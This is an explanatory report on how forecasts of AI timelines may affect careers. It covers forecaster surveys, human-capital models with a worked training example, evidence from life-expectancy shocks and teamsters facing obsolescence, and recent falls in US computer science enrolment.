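# How beliefs about AI timelines shape where technical talent goes

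## What researchers expect from AI, and how expectations could affect careers

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The full estimate is a probability distribution over dates, for example a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035, and some chance of never. People usually shorten it to the year by which they think the event is 50% likely, and call the timeline "short" if that year is near. Many students, engineers and researchers now hold short timelines. This could plausibly change what they study, how long they train and whom they work for, although direct evidence that it does is limited.

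Most people who discuss AI timelines are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasters' definitions differ on whether AGI must also do physical jobs and whether it must match an ordinary person or Einstein. These choices can shift a predicted date by years, so the date is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

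Capabilities work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems more capable. Safety work aims to prevent harm from them, and includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked survey respondents to count as safety research only work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks", which excludes any risk reduction that is a by-product of making systems more capable. In practice the two kinds of work overlap, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The leading AI companies, which train the most capable models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, hire for both.

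### What different groups forecast

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey is the largest of its kind, though it is now dated. Its main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to judge whether such machines could exist, regardless of whether anyone would use them. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060, so the forecast moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved by only one year.

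The same survey gives reasons not to rely on the figure. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automated, and their 50% date was 2116. A machine that outperforms workers at every task should be close to one that can do every job, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. Answers to the main question also varied with its wording. Respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked to give probabilities for set years. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. A date that a researcher first estimated while filling in the survey can hardly have guided their earlier career choices.

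People who work on catastrophic risks from AI give much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in that field answered a survey that defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The median date for a 25% chance was 2030. Several respondents said that physical jobs made their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The narrow spread partly reflects who attended, since people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to become leaders in AI safety.

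Forecasters can change their minds quickly, as those at the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, have shown. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerned the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before.

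In November, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by that date. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, which roughly means that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of such a system arriving before 2029.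 They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Heads of AI companies make looser forecasts. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts at roughly 2028 or 2029. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), reports that he spoke in April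 of a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June of three to five years. Kanchwala adds that other outlets reported longer windows in February, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower bar for what he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" adds exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories or symphonies. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. What Hassabis calls AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. If Legg still expects that gap, the two founders' forecasts for similar systems differ by several years, even though the headlines make them sound alike.

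| Forecast | Milestone | Physical work included? | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 50% by 2047, from the average of many people's distributions |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of 2025 roles | Yes | 2033, the median of 59 people's 50% years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | No | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows development |
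| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | No | Two to three years, with no probability attached |
| Legg, as reported by The Decoder | Cognitive tasks most people can do | No | 50% by 2028 |

The dates in the last column (2047, 2033, 2027) do not form a single falling series, because they refer to different milestones, come from different people, and are different sorts of quantity. Changes within a single row are better evidence, because the definition and the forecaster stay roughly fixed, and these changes have mostly been towards earlier dates. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to figures cited by Grace and colleagues.

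Recent evidence also gives short timelines some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Eighteen months of benchmarks and products cannot validate a date for AGI, but they make it harder to dismiss the leaders' forecasts as salesmanship.

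### From a forecast to a job

Beliefs about when AI will reach certain capabilities can affect careers in several ways. Someone who expects AI to supply a skill soon has fewer years to earn back the cost of learning it. A student may avoid a field that looks exposed to AI and choose another. People who think the important years are close may worry that they will miss them if they finish a degree. High pay at AI companies attracts people anyway, and may attract them more if they fear that AI will reduce their later earnings. A researcher who expects dangerous systems soon may turn to safety work while it can still make a difference. The same expectation can lead someone to join a leading AI company, stay there to have influence, or resign. Employers have a limited number of places, so a change in demand for these jobs does not necessarily change who holds them.

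These routes can affect the same decision in opposite ways. A short payoff period counts against a long doctorate in any subject, including AI safety, while worry about risk may make a doctorate in safety more attractive. A student considering a five-year degree also has reason to care about the 25% year as much as the 50% year, and the two were three years apart in the February survey.

Researchers may also hold opinions without acting on them. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority. But Grace and colleagues also asked about one central safety problem, that an advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Respondents generally rated this problem important, but not more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

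### Three readings of one correlation

If a survey finds that people at leading AI companies expect AGI sooner than researchers elsewhere do, the obvious explanation is self-selection, meaning that people who already thought AGI was near went to work where it was being built. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, shows signs of self-selection. Attendees of a conference devoted to AGI gave a median 50% date of 2040, compared with 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 2050 for members of a Greek AI association. People presumably chose the AGI conference because they already took AGI seriously, though the survey did not test this. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar concern that expert surveys in general may over-represent researchers who are optimistic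 about the field. Grace and colleagues looked for bias in who answered their survey invitation and found little, but their check could not detect selection in who became an AI researcher in the first place.

The job may also have led to the belief. Employees see unreleased models, hear their colleagues' forecasts every day, and have some incentive to think their work is momentous. A sceptic's essay, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, describes the community around near-term forecasts as people "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other", but it is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how beliefs spread. Beliefs influenced by the job can still be correct, since someone who watches a model do a colleague's work has real evidence of what it can do. If Todd's scoring is right, insiders' views may differ from outsiders' partly because insiders have better information.

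A third factor, most likely subfield, may instead have produced both the short timelines and the career choice. In an invented example, 100 researchers work on language models and 100 work in other areas. In the first group, 60 hold short timelines and 40% of the group join a leading company. In the second, 20 hold short timelines and 10% of the group join one. Belief has no effect on who joins within either group. Yet across both groups, 26 of the 80 people with short timelines (32.5%) join a company, compared with 24 of the 120 others (20%). The gap comes entirely from what people work on. Where people studied could have a similar effect. Grace and colleagues found in all three of their surveys that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

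A single survey, however large, cannot tell these readings apart, and neither can a single round of interviews, such as those with 97 AI researchers that bear on moves into safety work. Following the same people over time helps, because it shows whether the belief came before the move. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes one model for this, a three-year panel that repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth round, panellists again answered a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel is meant to track forecasts, and a version that also tracked employers and research topics would be far more useful for questions about careers. Even then, someone who has privately decided to join an AI company might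 adjust their timeline before they move.

Randomised experiments deal with the third factor more cleanly. Researchers show a forecast to a randomly chosen half of a group, then compare what the two halves plan or do. Random assignment means that subfield and background balance out on average. At least one experiment has done this with AI forecasts, and it bears on students' choice of field. The usual weakness is that such studies record intentions a few minutes after a small nudge, whereas a career follows from beliefs that people have held for months. A forecast can also change beliefs about more than the date. Among the 59 safety leaders, people with earlier AGI dates tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation (−0.25) is weak enough in so small a group to be chance. If an early forecast also frightens people, a later move into safety work might owe more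 to the fear than to the date.

Sudden shifts in published forecasts offer a natural experiment. November 2026 looks like a good but flawed example, because several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward within days of a single report. An analyst could compare job applications, deferrals of study and resignations before and after, ideally between people who follow such forecasts and similar people who do not. However, Lifland and colleagues published their new dates together with a call to pause or slow frontier development, so readers received an argument about danger along with the forecast. Mowshowitz also complained that much of the updating was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If so, the best-informed people had updated earlier, and the date of the report marks the change only for everyone else. By early December, less than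 a month after the report, few of the career changes it might have caused could have happened yet.

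## How a shorter payoff period changes the value of learning a skill

Economists treat training as an investment. A student gives up pay now, and often pays fees, in return for higher pay for as long as the skill stays useful. In 1967, Yoram Ben-Porath used this idea to model a whole working life. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, describe his model as one in which people divide effort and time between producing now and building skill. A year of training costs the same whether the skill will be useful for 40 years or for ten, but it returns far less over ten. People who expect a skill to earn a return for fewer years, and so have a shorter payoff period, should therefore train less. This also helps explain why people do most of their studying when they are young.

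The trainee's expectations matter because the trainee usually bears the cost of training. Gary Becker explained why in 1962, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) restates his argument. A worker with a skill that any employer can use will leave unless the current employer pays the full market wage for it, so the employer never recovers what it spent on training. Workers instead pay for the training by accepting low wages while they learn, so they bear the loss if AI later makes the skill worthless.

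### A worked example

Suppose an untrained worker earns 1 a year. A student earns 0.3 a year during five years of training and 2 a year afterwards. Training therefore costs 0.7 a year for five years and then adds 1 a year. The interest rate is 5%. AI also has an annual risk, h, of ending the extra pay, after which trained workers also earn 1. This risk begins on the first day of training, so the skill can lose its value before the student finishes training.

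The sums are simplest if pay arrives continuously and nobody retires. (At the risks that matter here, retirement decades away makes almost no difference.) A payment t years away is then worth e^(−0.05t) of its face value today. For a student who must see the training out, the cost in today's terms is

0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.25)) / 0.05 = 3.10,

or about three years of untrained pay. The extra pay starts in year five and arrives only if the skill still has its value, which at time t has probability e^(−ht). Its expected value today is

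e^(−5(0.05 + h)) / (0.05 + h).

With no risk, this comes to 15.6, five times the cost. It falls quickly as h rises and equals the cost at h = 10.1%. At higher values of h, the student is better off not starting.

Now suppose the student can quit as soon as the skill loses its value and go back to earning 1. The gain is unchanged, but the student pays the 0.7 a year only while the skill is still worth learning. The expected cost becomes

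0.7 × (1 − e^(−5(0.05 + h))) / (0.05 + h).

Both sides now have the same denominator, so it cancels. Training pays if e^(−5(0.05 + h)) is more than 0.7/1.7, or 0.412. This means 5 × (0.05 + h) must be less than 0.887, so h must be below 12.7%.

| Annual risk | Expected gain in pay | Net value if the student must finish | Net value if the student can quit | Value of being able to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
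| 0% | 15.58 | +12.48 | +12.48 | 0 |
| 5% | 6.07 | +2.97 | +3.31 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 3.15 | +0.05 | +0.69 | 0.63 |
| 12% | 2.51 | −0.58 | +0.16 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 1.84 | −1.26 | −0.37 | 0.88 |

Amounts are in years of untrained pay. The last column shows the value of being able to quit, which accounts for the whole gap between the two thresholds. At a risk of 10% a year, the skill has a 39% chance of losing its value before training ends. If that happens, a student who has to finish the course keeps paying for it, while one who can leave stops. At a risk of 12% a year, the training is a slightly good investment only if the student can leave.

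These thresholds correspond to AI timelines. At a constant risk of 10.1% a year, the skill has a 50% chance of losing its value within 6.8 years, and at 12.7%, within 5.4 years. The AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey gave a median AGI date of 2033, about seven years away. If the extra pay ends when AGI arrives, someone with that timeline is almost exactly at the threshold for starting this course. But AI could overtake a particular skill well before AGI, or the skill could keep some value after it.

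Uncertainty about the timeline matters as well as its midpoint. If the student knew that the skill would become worthless exactly 6.8 years after training began, they would lose 1.7 years of pay by starting, and would break even only if the skill lasted 9.4 years. If the student instead faces a constant risk, with a 50% chance that the skill becomes worthless within 6.8 years, training breaks even because there is a 13% chance that the skill lasts more than 20 years. People who are confident that AGI will arrive around a certain date therefore have more reason to skip long training than people with the same midpoint who are very unsure.

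The length of the training matters even more. If it took two years instead of five and led to the same pay, it would be worth starting at any risk below 31% for a student who must finish, or below 39% for one who can quit. This is one reason people with short timelines dispute the value of doctorates in particular.

The example assumes that AI leaves untrained pay alone. If the same event ended everybody's pay, the student would no longer miss out on a wage of 1, so a student who had to finish would face the 12.7% threshold too. Given the same annual risk, someone pessimistic about all human work therefore has slightly more reason to train than someone pessimistic about one skill. This comparison covers only income, not how either person would live afterwards.

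### How people respond when their horizon changes

Very few people have had good reason to expect their skills to lose their value by a particular date. But many have learned that they will live longer or shorter than they expected, and economists have used such cases to test whether the length of the payoff period affects training.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that usually appears in adulthood and shortens life. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so people with and without it come from similar families, and later differences between them are more likely to come from the disease than from upbringing. People with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance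 with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, which means that a 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with roughly 10% less college attendance. The shorter payoff period may not explain the whole difference, because Huntington's can also affect mood and thinking, and illness can interrupt a degree.

A sudden improvement in health tests the opposite case, a longer payoff period. In Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, deaths in childbirth fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 births as the government expanded free maternity care, provided ambulances and controlled malaria. Women there had about five children on average, so their lifetime risk at the old rate was around 9%. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, used this fall to separate the incentive to study from the effects of being healthier at school. Childbirth kills women after they have left school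 but early in their working lives, so a lower risk gives girls more years in which to expect a return on their education without changing their health as pupils.

The study compared changes in girls' and boys' education over time, and tested whether girls gained more relative to boys in those of the country's 19 districts where childbirth safety had improved more. The effect of a new school that helped boys and girls equally would cancel out. The fall in maternal deaths raised a 15-year-old girl's expected years of life before 65 by 1.5 years, or 4.1%. Among girls young enough to change their schooling in response, literacy rose by about one percentage point and schooling by 0.17 years, or 4%. The elasticity was between 0.6 and 1.0, close to the estimate for Huntington's.

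Two very different settings point to a real payoff-period effect, but its size in years is modest. In a simple model by Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, every year of school raises pay by the same percentage and costs only lost earnings. For someone with a known lifespan, that model implies an extra year of school for each extra year of life, but the measured response was 0.11 years. Families have many other reasons to keep a child in school or take one out, and each further year of study probably adds less than the last. The researchers also had no data on how long Sri Lankan parents expected their daughters to live. They assumed that parents noticed the change, which is plausible because it was large and visible.

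These results may not fully carry over to AI, despite the similar elasticities, because death ends every kind of income, whereas obsolescence may end only the extra pay from one skill. A programmer whose specialism loses its value can still retrain, and will still need an income for decades. People therefore have a reason to look for transferable skills or to save, and the studies of life expectancy have little equivalent to either response. AI could also raise the return to some skills while removing the return to others, so someone with a short timeline might change what they study without studying any less.

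An AI timeline is also less certain than a genetic test, which is nearly certain, or the fall in maternal deaths that Sri Lankan villagers could see. It is a disputed forecast, and the forecaster may revise it within months. Students may reasonably give it less weight than a diagnosis, or wait to see whether it changes, especially if they can quit their training later.

The health studies also don't show how wages change when many people avoid the same skill. A Huntington's carrier who skips college does not noticeably change graduates' wages, but if thousands of students avoid a skill because they fear AI, they make it scarcer, and those who do learn it may earn more.

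### Technical skills already age quickly

Even without AGI, the extra pay in the worked example would decline over time rather than stay at 1 until a sudden end. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used more than 22 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 to measure how fast the skills employers ask for change. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or become at least 20 times more frequent since then. They called a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or fallen to a fifth of that frequency by 2019. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) changed fastest. The share of STEM advertisements asking for machine learning or AI skills rose from 3.9% to 20.4%.

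In Deming and Noray's account, workers learn on the job while their older skills become obsolete. Learning builds up from year to year in a field that changes slowly, but workers in a fast-changing field must keep learning new tasks from scratch, so experience adds less to their pay. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business therefore have their largest pay advantage over other graduates when they start work. In an earlier version of the research, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, the advantage of applied STEM degrees fell by more than half in the first decade. These graduates still earned more as they got older, but other graduates were catching up.

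Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were five percentage points more likely to be in STEM jobs at 24, but no more likely at 40. Deming and Noray's explanation is that fast learners gain most in jobs where what they learn keeps its value. Some of the most able people were therefore already leaving technical work by their thirties for a reason unrelated to AGI, and a study of AI timelines and careers would need to account for that.

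Suppose the extra pay in the worked example halves every ten years after training, on top of the risk that it ends suddenly. A student who must finish the training should then start only if that risk is at most about 6.4%, down from 10.1%. Because skills lose value through ordinary ageing, the student can accept less risk from AI. A degree that pays most in the first few years loses less from an early cut-off than one that pays most later. A short timeline therefore counts more heavily against careers such as medicine or academic research, where people train for a long time and reach their best pay in middle age, than against a quick technical qualification with the same lifetime value.

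### When everyone else reacts too

Students choose a field several years before they can work in it, and this delay can produce cycles. In the cobweb model, students assume today's pay will last. High pay for engineers attracts many students, who graduate together and push pay down. Low pay then discourages the next group, which causes a shortage a few years later. Richard Freeman applied the idea to American engineers in 1976.

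Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly people and wages respond. Suppose pay is 20% above normal and attracts so many students that pay is 10% below normal when they graduate. The low pay then deters enough people that the next group's pay is 5% above normal, and the cycle fades. If each response were larger than the change that caused it, the swings would grow.

Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen replied in 2004 that engineering students are more forward-looking than this. They argued that enrolment responds to expected career earnings and that students partly anticipate changes in demand. Such students would not make the same mistake in every cycle, but booms and shortages can still occur because nobody foresees every change in demand and engineers take years to train.

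The disagreement matters for AI timelines because a pure cobweb student ignores forecasts and leaves a field only when graduates struggle to find work, whatever the cause. A forward-looking student may leave while pay and hiring are still strong, because of what they expect AI to do. If computer science enrolment falls after a weak year for graduate hiring, either kind of student could explain it. Showing that forecasts mattered would require a fall in enrolment before the jobs market weakened, or direct evidence about students' beliefs. A forward-looking student should also consider how many others will leave, because those who stay could do well if fear of AI drives people out of a field faster than AI reduces demand for workers.

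*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models pay in an occupation under threat. People live for two periods, young and old, and choose an occupation knowing that demand for the threatened one may collapse at any time with a constant probability. Young people hesitate to enter it, so there are fewer workers and employers have to pay more. This extra pay, the obsolescence rent, compensates entrants for the risk that their skill will suddenly lose its value. Pay is higher during this period of "anticipatory dread" than before anyone saw the threat, and it falls sharply if demand collapses.

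In the worked example, a student who must finish the training would refuse to start if the risk were 15% a year and trained pay stayed at 2. If enough students refused, trained pay would rise, and at about 2.7 this student would start. How far pay actually rises depends on how easily employers can do without the skill.

The rent also depends on workers' ability to leave. If every worker could switch occupations freely in each period, nobody would risk being stuck and there would be no rent. If only some can switch, the occupation's workforce gets older, because older workers have fewer working years to lose and move in for the high pay, while young workers stay away.

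Cavounidis and colleagues tested this on American teamsters, the men who drove horse-drawn wagons. By about 1910 it was clear that motor trucks were coming, but only around 10,000 were on the road, and they did not take over local freight until after the First World War. The number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930. Men aged 20 in 1910 were about two-thirds as likely to become teamsters over the next decade as men of that age had been in the decade before. Entry increased among the oldest workers, which is hard to explain if an occupation ages only because its existing workers cannot easily leave.

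Union pay scales in five cities moved in the expected direction. By 1919 teamsters' wages had risen 8.1% relative to those in similar trades, and they dropped 19.8% the following year. The rise is only marginally significant, and the war is an obvious alternative explanation. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that rail freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920 apart from a dip in 1919, which makes a general surge in haulage less likely. The workers' ages, taken from nationwide census records, are stronger evidence than the wages.

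The researchers found a similar pattern in recent data, using Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to displace each occupation by 2030. Between 2005 and 2019, employment in an occupation with an estimated risk of 100% grew 3.5% a year more slowly than in one with no estimated risk, but weekly earnings grew about 0.4% a year faster. The workforce in high-risk occupations also aged faster, which may explain some of the rise in earnings, since older workers tend to earn more.

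Rising pay is therefore a poor guide to whether a field is safe from AI. If pay is rising and many young people are entering the field, employers probably want more workers. But pay can also rise while the workforce shrinks and ages, which may mean people are staying away because they doubt the field's future. Cavounidis and colleagues suggest that the ages of new entrants may be a better sign of workers' beliefs than wages are.

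### Models in which AI also changes how people learn

The discussion so far covers only AI's effect on what a skill will earn. AI also changes how quickly people learn and how tempting it is to avoid learning. Recent economic models are meant to include both of these effects.

In *Training for Obsolescence?*, Peterson (2025) considers a school or education ministry dividing students' time between skills. The skills that AI makes easier to teach, such as routine programming, may also be the ones it will replace at work. A "naive" planner sees that students are learning to code faster and gives coding more time. An "informed" planner also foresees that AI will lower the pay for coding. The gap between their choices grows as AI spreads, so the naive planner wastes more of students' time the better AI becomes. The naive planner's mistake is failing to connect two effects of the same technology,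 unlike in the cobweb model, where students fail to predict what other students will do.

Peterson tested the central assumption with a small survey. Twenty educators each rated how much AI would improve the teaching of eight skills, covering 90 skills in total. He compared their ratings with an index, built with a language model, of how easily AI could replace each skill at work over the next five to ten years. The two were moderately correlated (0.38, where 1 means identical rankings). Both measures are untested predictions, one from a small group of volunteers and the other from a language model, so the result shows little more than that the assumption is plausible. Peterson also shows that partial training can be the worst choice. If AI replaces intermediate programming but basic literacy and real expertise remain useful, a naive planner may lead students to the intermediate level, where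 the return is lowest.

A student with a short AI timeline has some protection against this, since they are already asking what a skill will be worth later. But they still depend on what their school offers and, once they start work, on how their employer uses AI. Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI sometimes fails but otherwise does a task better than its workers. Keeping workers involved reduces output today but builds skill that the firm may need when the AI fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can move, the firm may concentrate on the most skilled instead, because they are worth competing for and care most about jobs that build their skills. Someone choosing between two jobs at the same salary might reasonably prefer the one where people still do the difficult parts of the work.

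Fudenberg and Levine model a lone researcher who chooses in each period between a short project that pays off now and a long one that pays more later. An unskilled researcher is more likely to succeed with AI, but learns only by working without it. If researchers had perfect self-control, access to AI could never make them worse off, since they could ignore it. But Fudenberg and Levine assume that resisting temptation lowers the researcher's utility, and that this loss rises steeply with the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the one the researcher accepts.

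Having to resist temptation can make AI harmful even to someone who never uses it. In an invented example, an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI. Success on a short project is worth 1 immediately, and success on a long one brings a later payoff worth 1.5 in today's terms. Resisting temptation reduces the researcher's total payoff by 0.8 times the square of the gap between the best expected immediate payoff available and that of the chosen option. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.40 and the long one 0.47, so the researcher chooses the long one. AI raises the best immediate payoff to 0.80, which reduces the value of working alone to 0.27 on the short project and 0.09 on the long one. A researcher who cares enough about the future to keep working without AI in order to learn will therefore switch to the short project. Fudenberg and Levine call this reversal.

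AI can also lead a researcher to hand over a long project and learn nothing from it ("blowing off"), or to abandon long projects for short ones done with AI ("discouragement"). In some cases, AI instead encourages people to learn. Skilled people are more tempted by quick projects because they can succeed at one whenever they like, and this can make it rational to remain unskilled. AI brings the same temptation to unskilled people, so staying unskilled is less appealing and some choose to learn.

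The theory is too stylised to show how common each response is. Fudenberg and Levine cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance left software engineers with weaker skills and no significant gain in efficiency. Skill losses were largest among those who delegated whole tasks. The experiment supports the assumption that people learn less when AI does the work, but it does not test the effects of temptation.

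The model contains no AI timeline, but the weight a researcher gives to the future is a close substitute. For a given value of the long project, researchers who give the future little weight use AI and stay unskilled, while more patient ones may work without it and learn. A belief that expertise will soon lose its value would have much the same effect as impatience, because it reduces the benefit a researcher expects from becoming skilled. A junior researcher with a short timeline might therefore enrol in the same doctorate as everyone else but build less expertise during it, a difference that data on enrolment and job moves would not show.

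## Whether students avoid fields they expect AI to take over

In the United States, computer science enrolment began to fall sharply in 2025 after years of growth. This could be due to forecasts that AI will replace programmers, or to the trouble recent graduates were already having finding a first job, or both.

Expecting AGI soon gives a student reason to prefer one field over another only if the student also believes that AI will reach some jobs later than others, or that certain jobs, such as nursing, will still need people. A student who expects AI to overtake people at nearly all cognitive work by 2033, for example, may see little point in swapping programming for law. Most of the evidence on choice of subject concerns beliefs about which jobs AI will affect, and much less concerns beliefs about when.

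### Enrolment in computer science

In autumn 2025, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences at US four-year institutions fell 8.1%, to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Graduate enrolment fell 14.0%, to about 190,000. The Clearinghouse, a non-profit, collects records from colleges that account for 97% of enrolment at US degree-granting institutions. The 3.6% four-year decline that people sometimes quote for the same term covers only colleges that mainly award two-year associate degrees but also offer some bachelor's degrees, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

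The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports declines in spring 2026 of 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year ones from a year earlier. These largely reflect the same missing students as the preceding autumn's declines, so the two sets of figures should not be added together. The center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) estimates further declines in autumn 2026 of 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year ones and 10.4% at graduate level, while enrolment across all subjects barely changed. These estimates cover only colleges that reported in every year compared, and the final figures, due in January, may differ.

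Total enrolment reacts slowly because it includes people who chose their subject years ago. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* tracks new students separately, using 83 university computing units that supplied complete figures every year from 2020. The number of new computer science majors in these units fell 12.9%, from 23,712 in 2024 to 20,664 in 2025, but was still 19% higher than in 2020. Total enrolment in the same units fell only 4.1%. It could keep falling for some years after the number of new majors stops falling, as the largest intakes graduate.

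Students earned a record 32,266 computer science bachelor's degrees in 2025, 48.5% more than five years before. Employers therefore had more new graduates to choose from just as fewer students were starting the degree. Most of those who started in 2025 will not look for work until about 2029.

The graduate figures are weaker evidence of AI's influence. International students make up more than half of new master's admissions in some departments, and the Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of the fall. Across all subjects, international graduate enrollment fell 5.9% in autumn 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites affordability and limits on federal loans for graduate students.

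If a shorter payoff period were causing the decline, the longest courses should lose the most students. In the Taulbee data, the number of new computer science doctoral students did fall more than the number of new master's students, by 15.0% compared with 10.3%. But universities limit doctoral places according to funding and supervisors' time, so the smaller intake may not mean that fewer people wanted to enrol.

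*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists calculated a displacement risk for each of more than 180 majors, based on the automation risk of the jobs its recent graduates held between 2022 and 2024. They found a statistically significant shift away from the riskier majors, and no such pattern before 2024–25. In 2025–26, enrolment fell by more than 10% in both computer science and computer programming, while it grew by about 3% on average in healthcare and engineering.

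### Why exposed degrees as a group are still growing

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found what looks like the opposite. They sorted degrees into five groups by exposure to AI, and enrolment in the most exposed group was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science, which is in that group, was shrinking, but growth in engineering and other subjects more than made up for it.

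The two analyses measure AI's effect on jobs differently. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a widely used score for each occupation, which is higher when AI is likely to be good at more of its tasks. They then averaged these scores for each degree across the jobs held by its graduates aged 22 to 27, using census data from 2009 to 2019. A high score can mean that AI will replace workers or that it will make them more productive, so an engineer who checks designs faster with AI and a junior programmer whose tasks AI can complete alone may both count as highly exposed. Goldman's index is meant to capture only the risk of displacement. Engineering therefore ranks near the top for exposure in Eckhardt and Goldschlag's analysis, while Lichtenberg describes it as a lower-risk choice on Goldman's index.

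Reclassifying engineering from exposed to safe can reverse the result. Suppose 600 students take computer science, 700 take engineering and 2,000 take business. Computer science then loses 8% of its students (48 people), engineering gains 5% (35) and business gains 1% (20). If all three subjects count as exposed, the exposed group grows by seven students. If engineering counts as safe, the exposed group shrinks by 28, even though the students' choices haven't changed.

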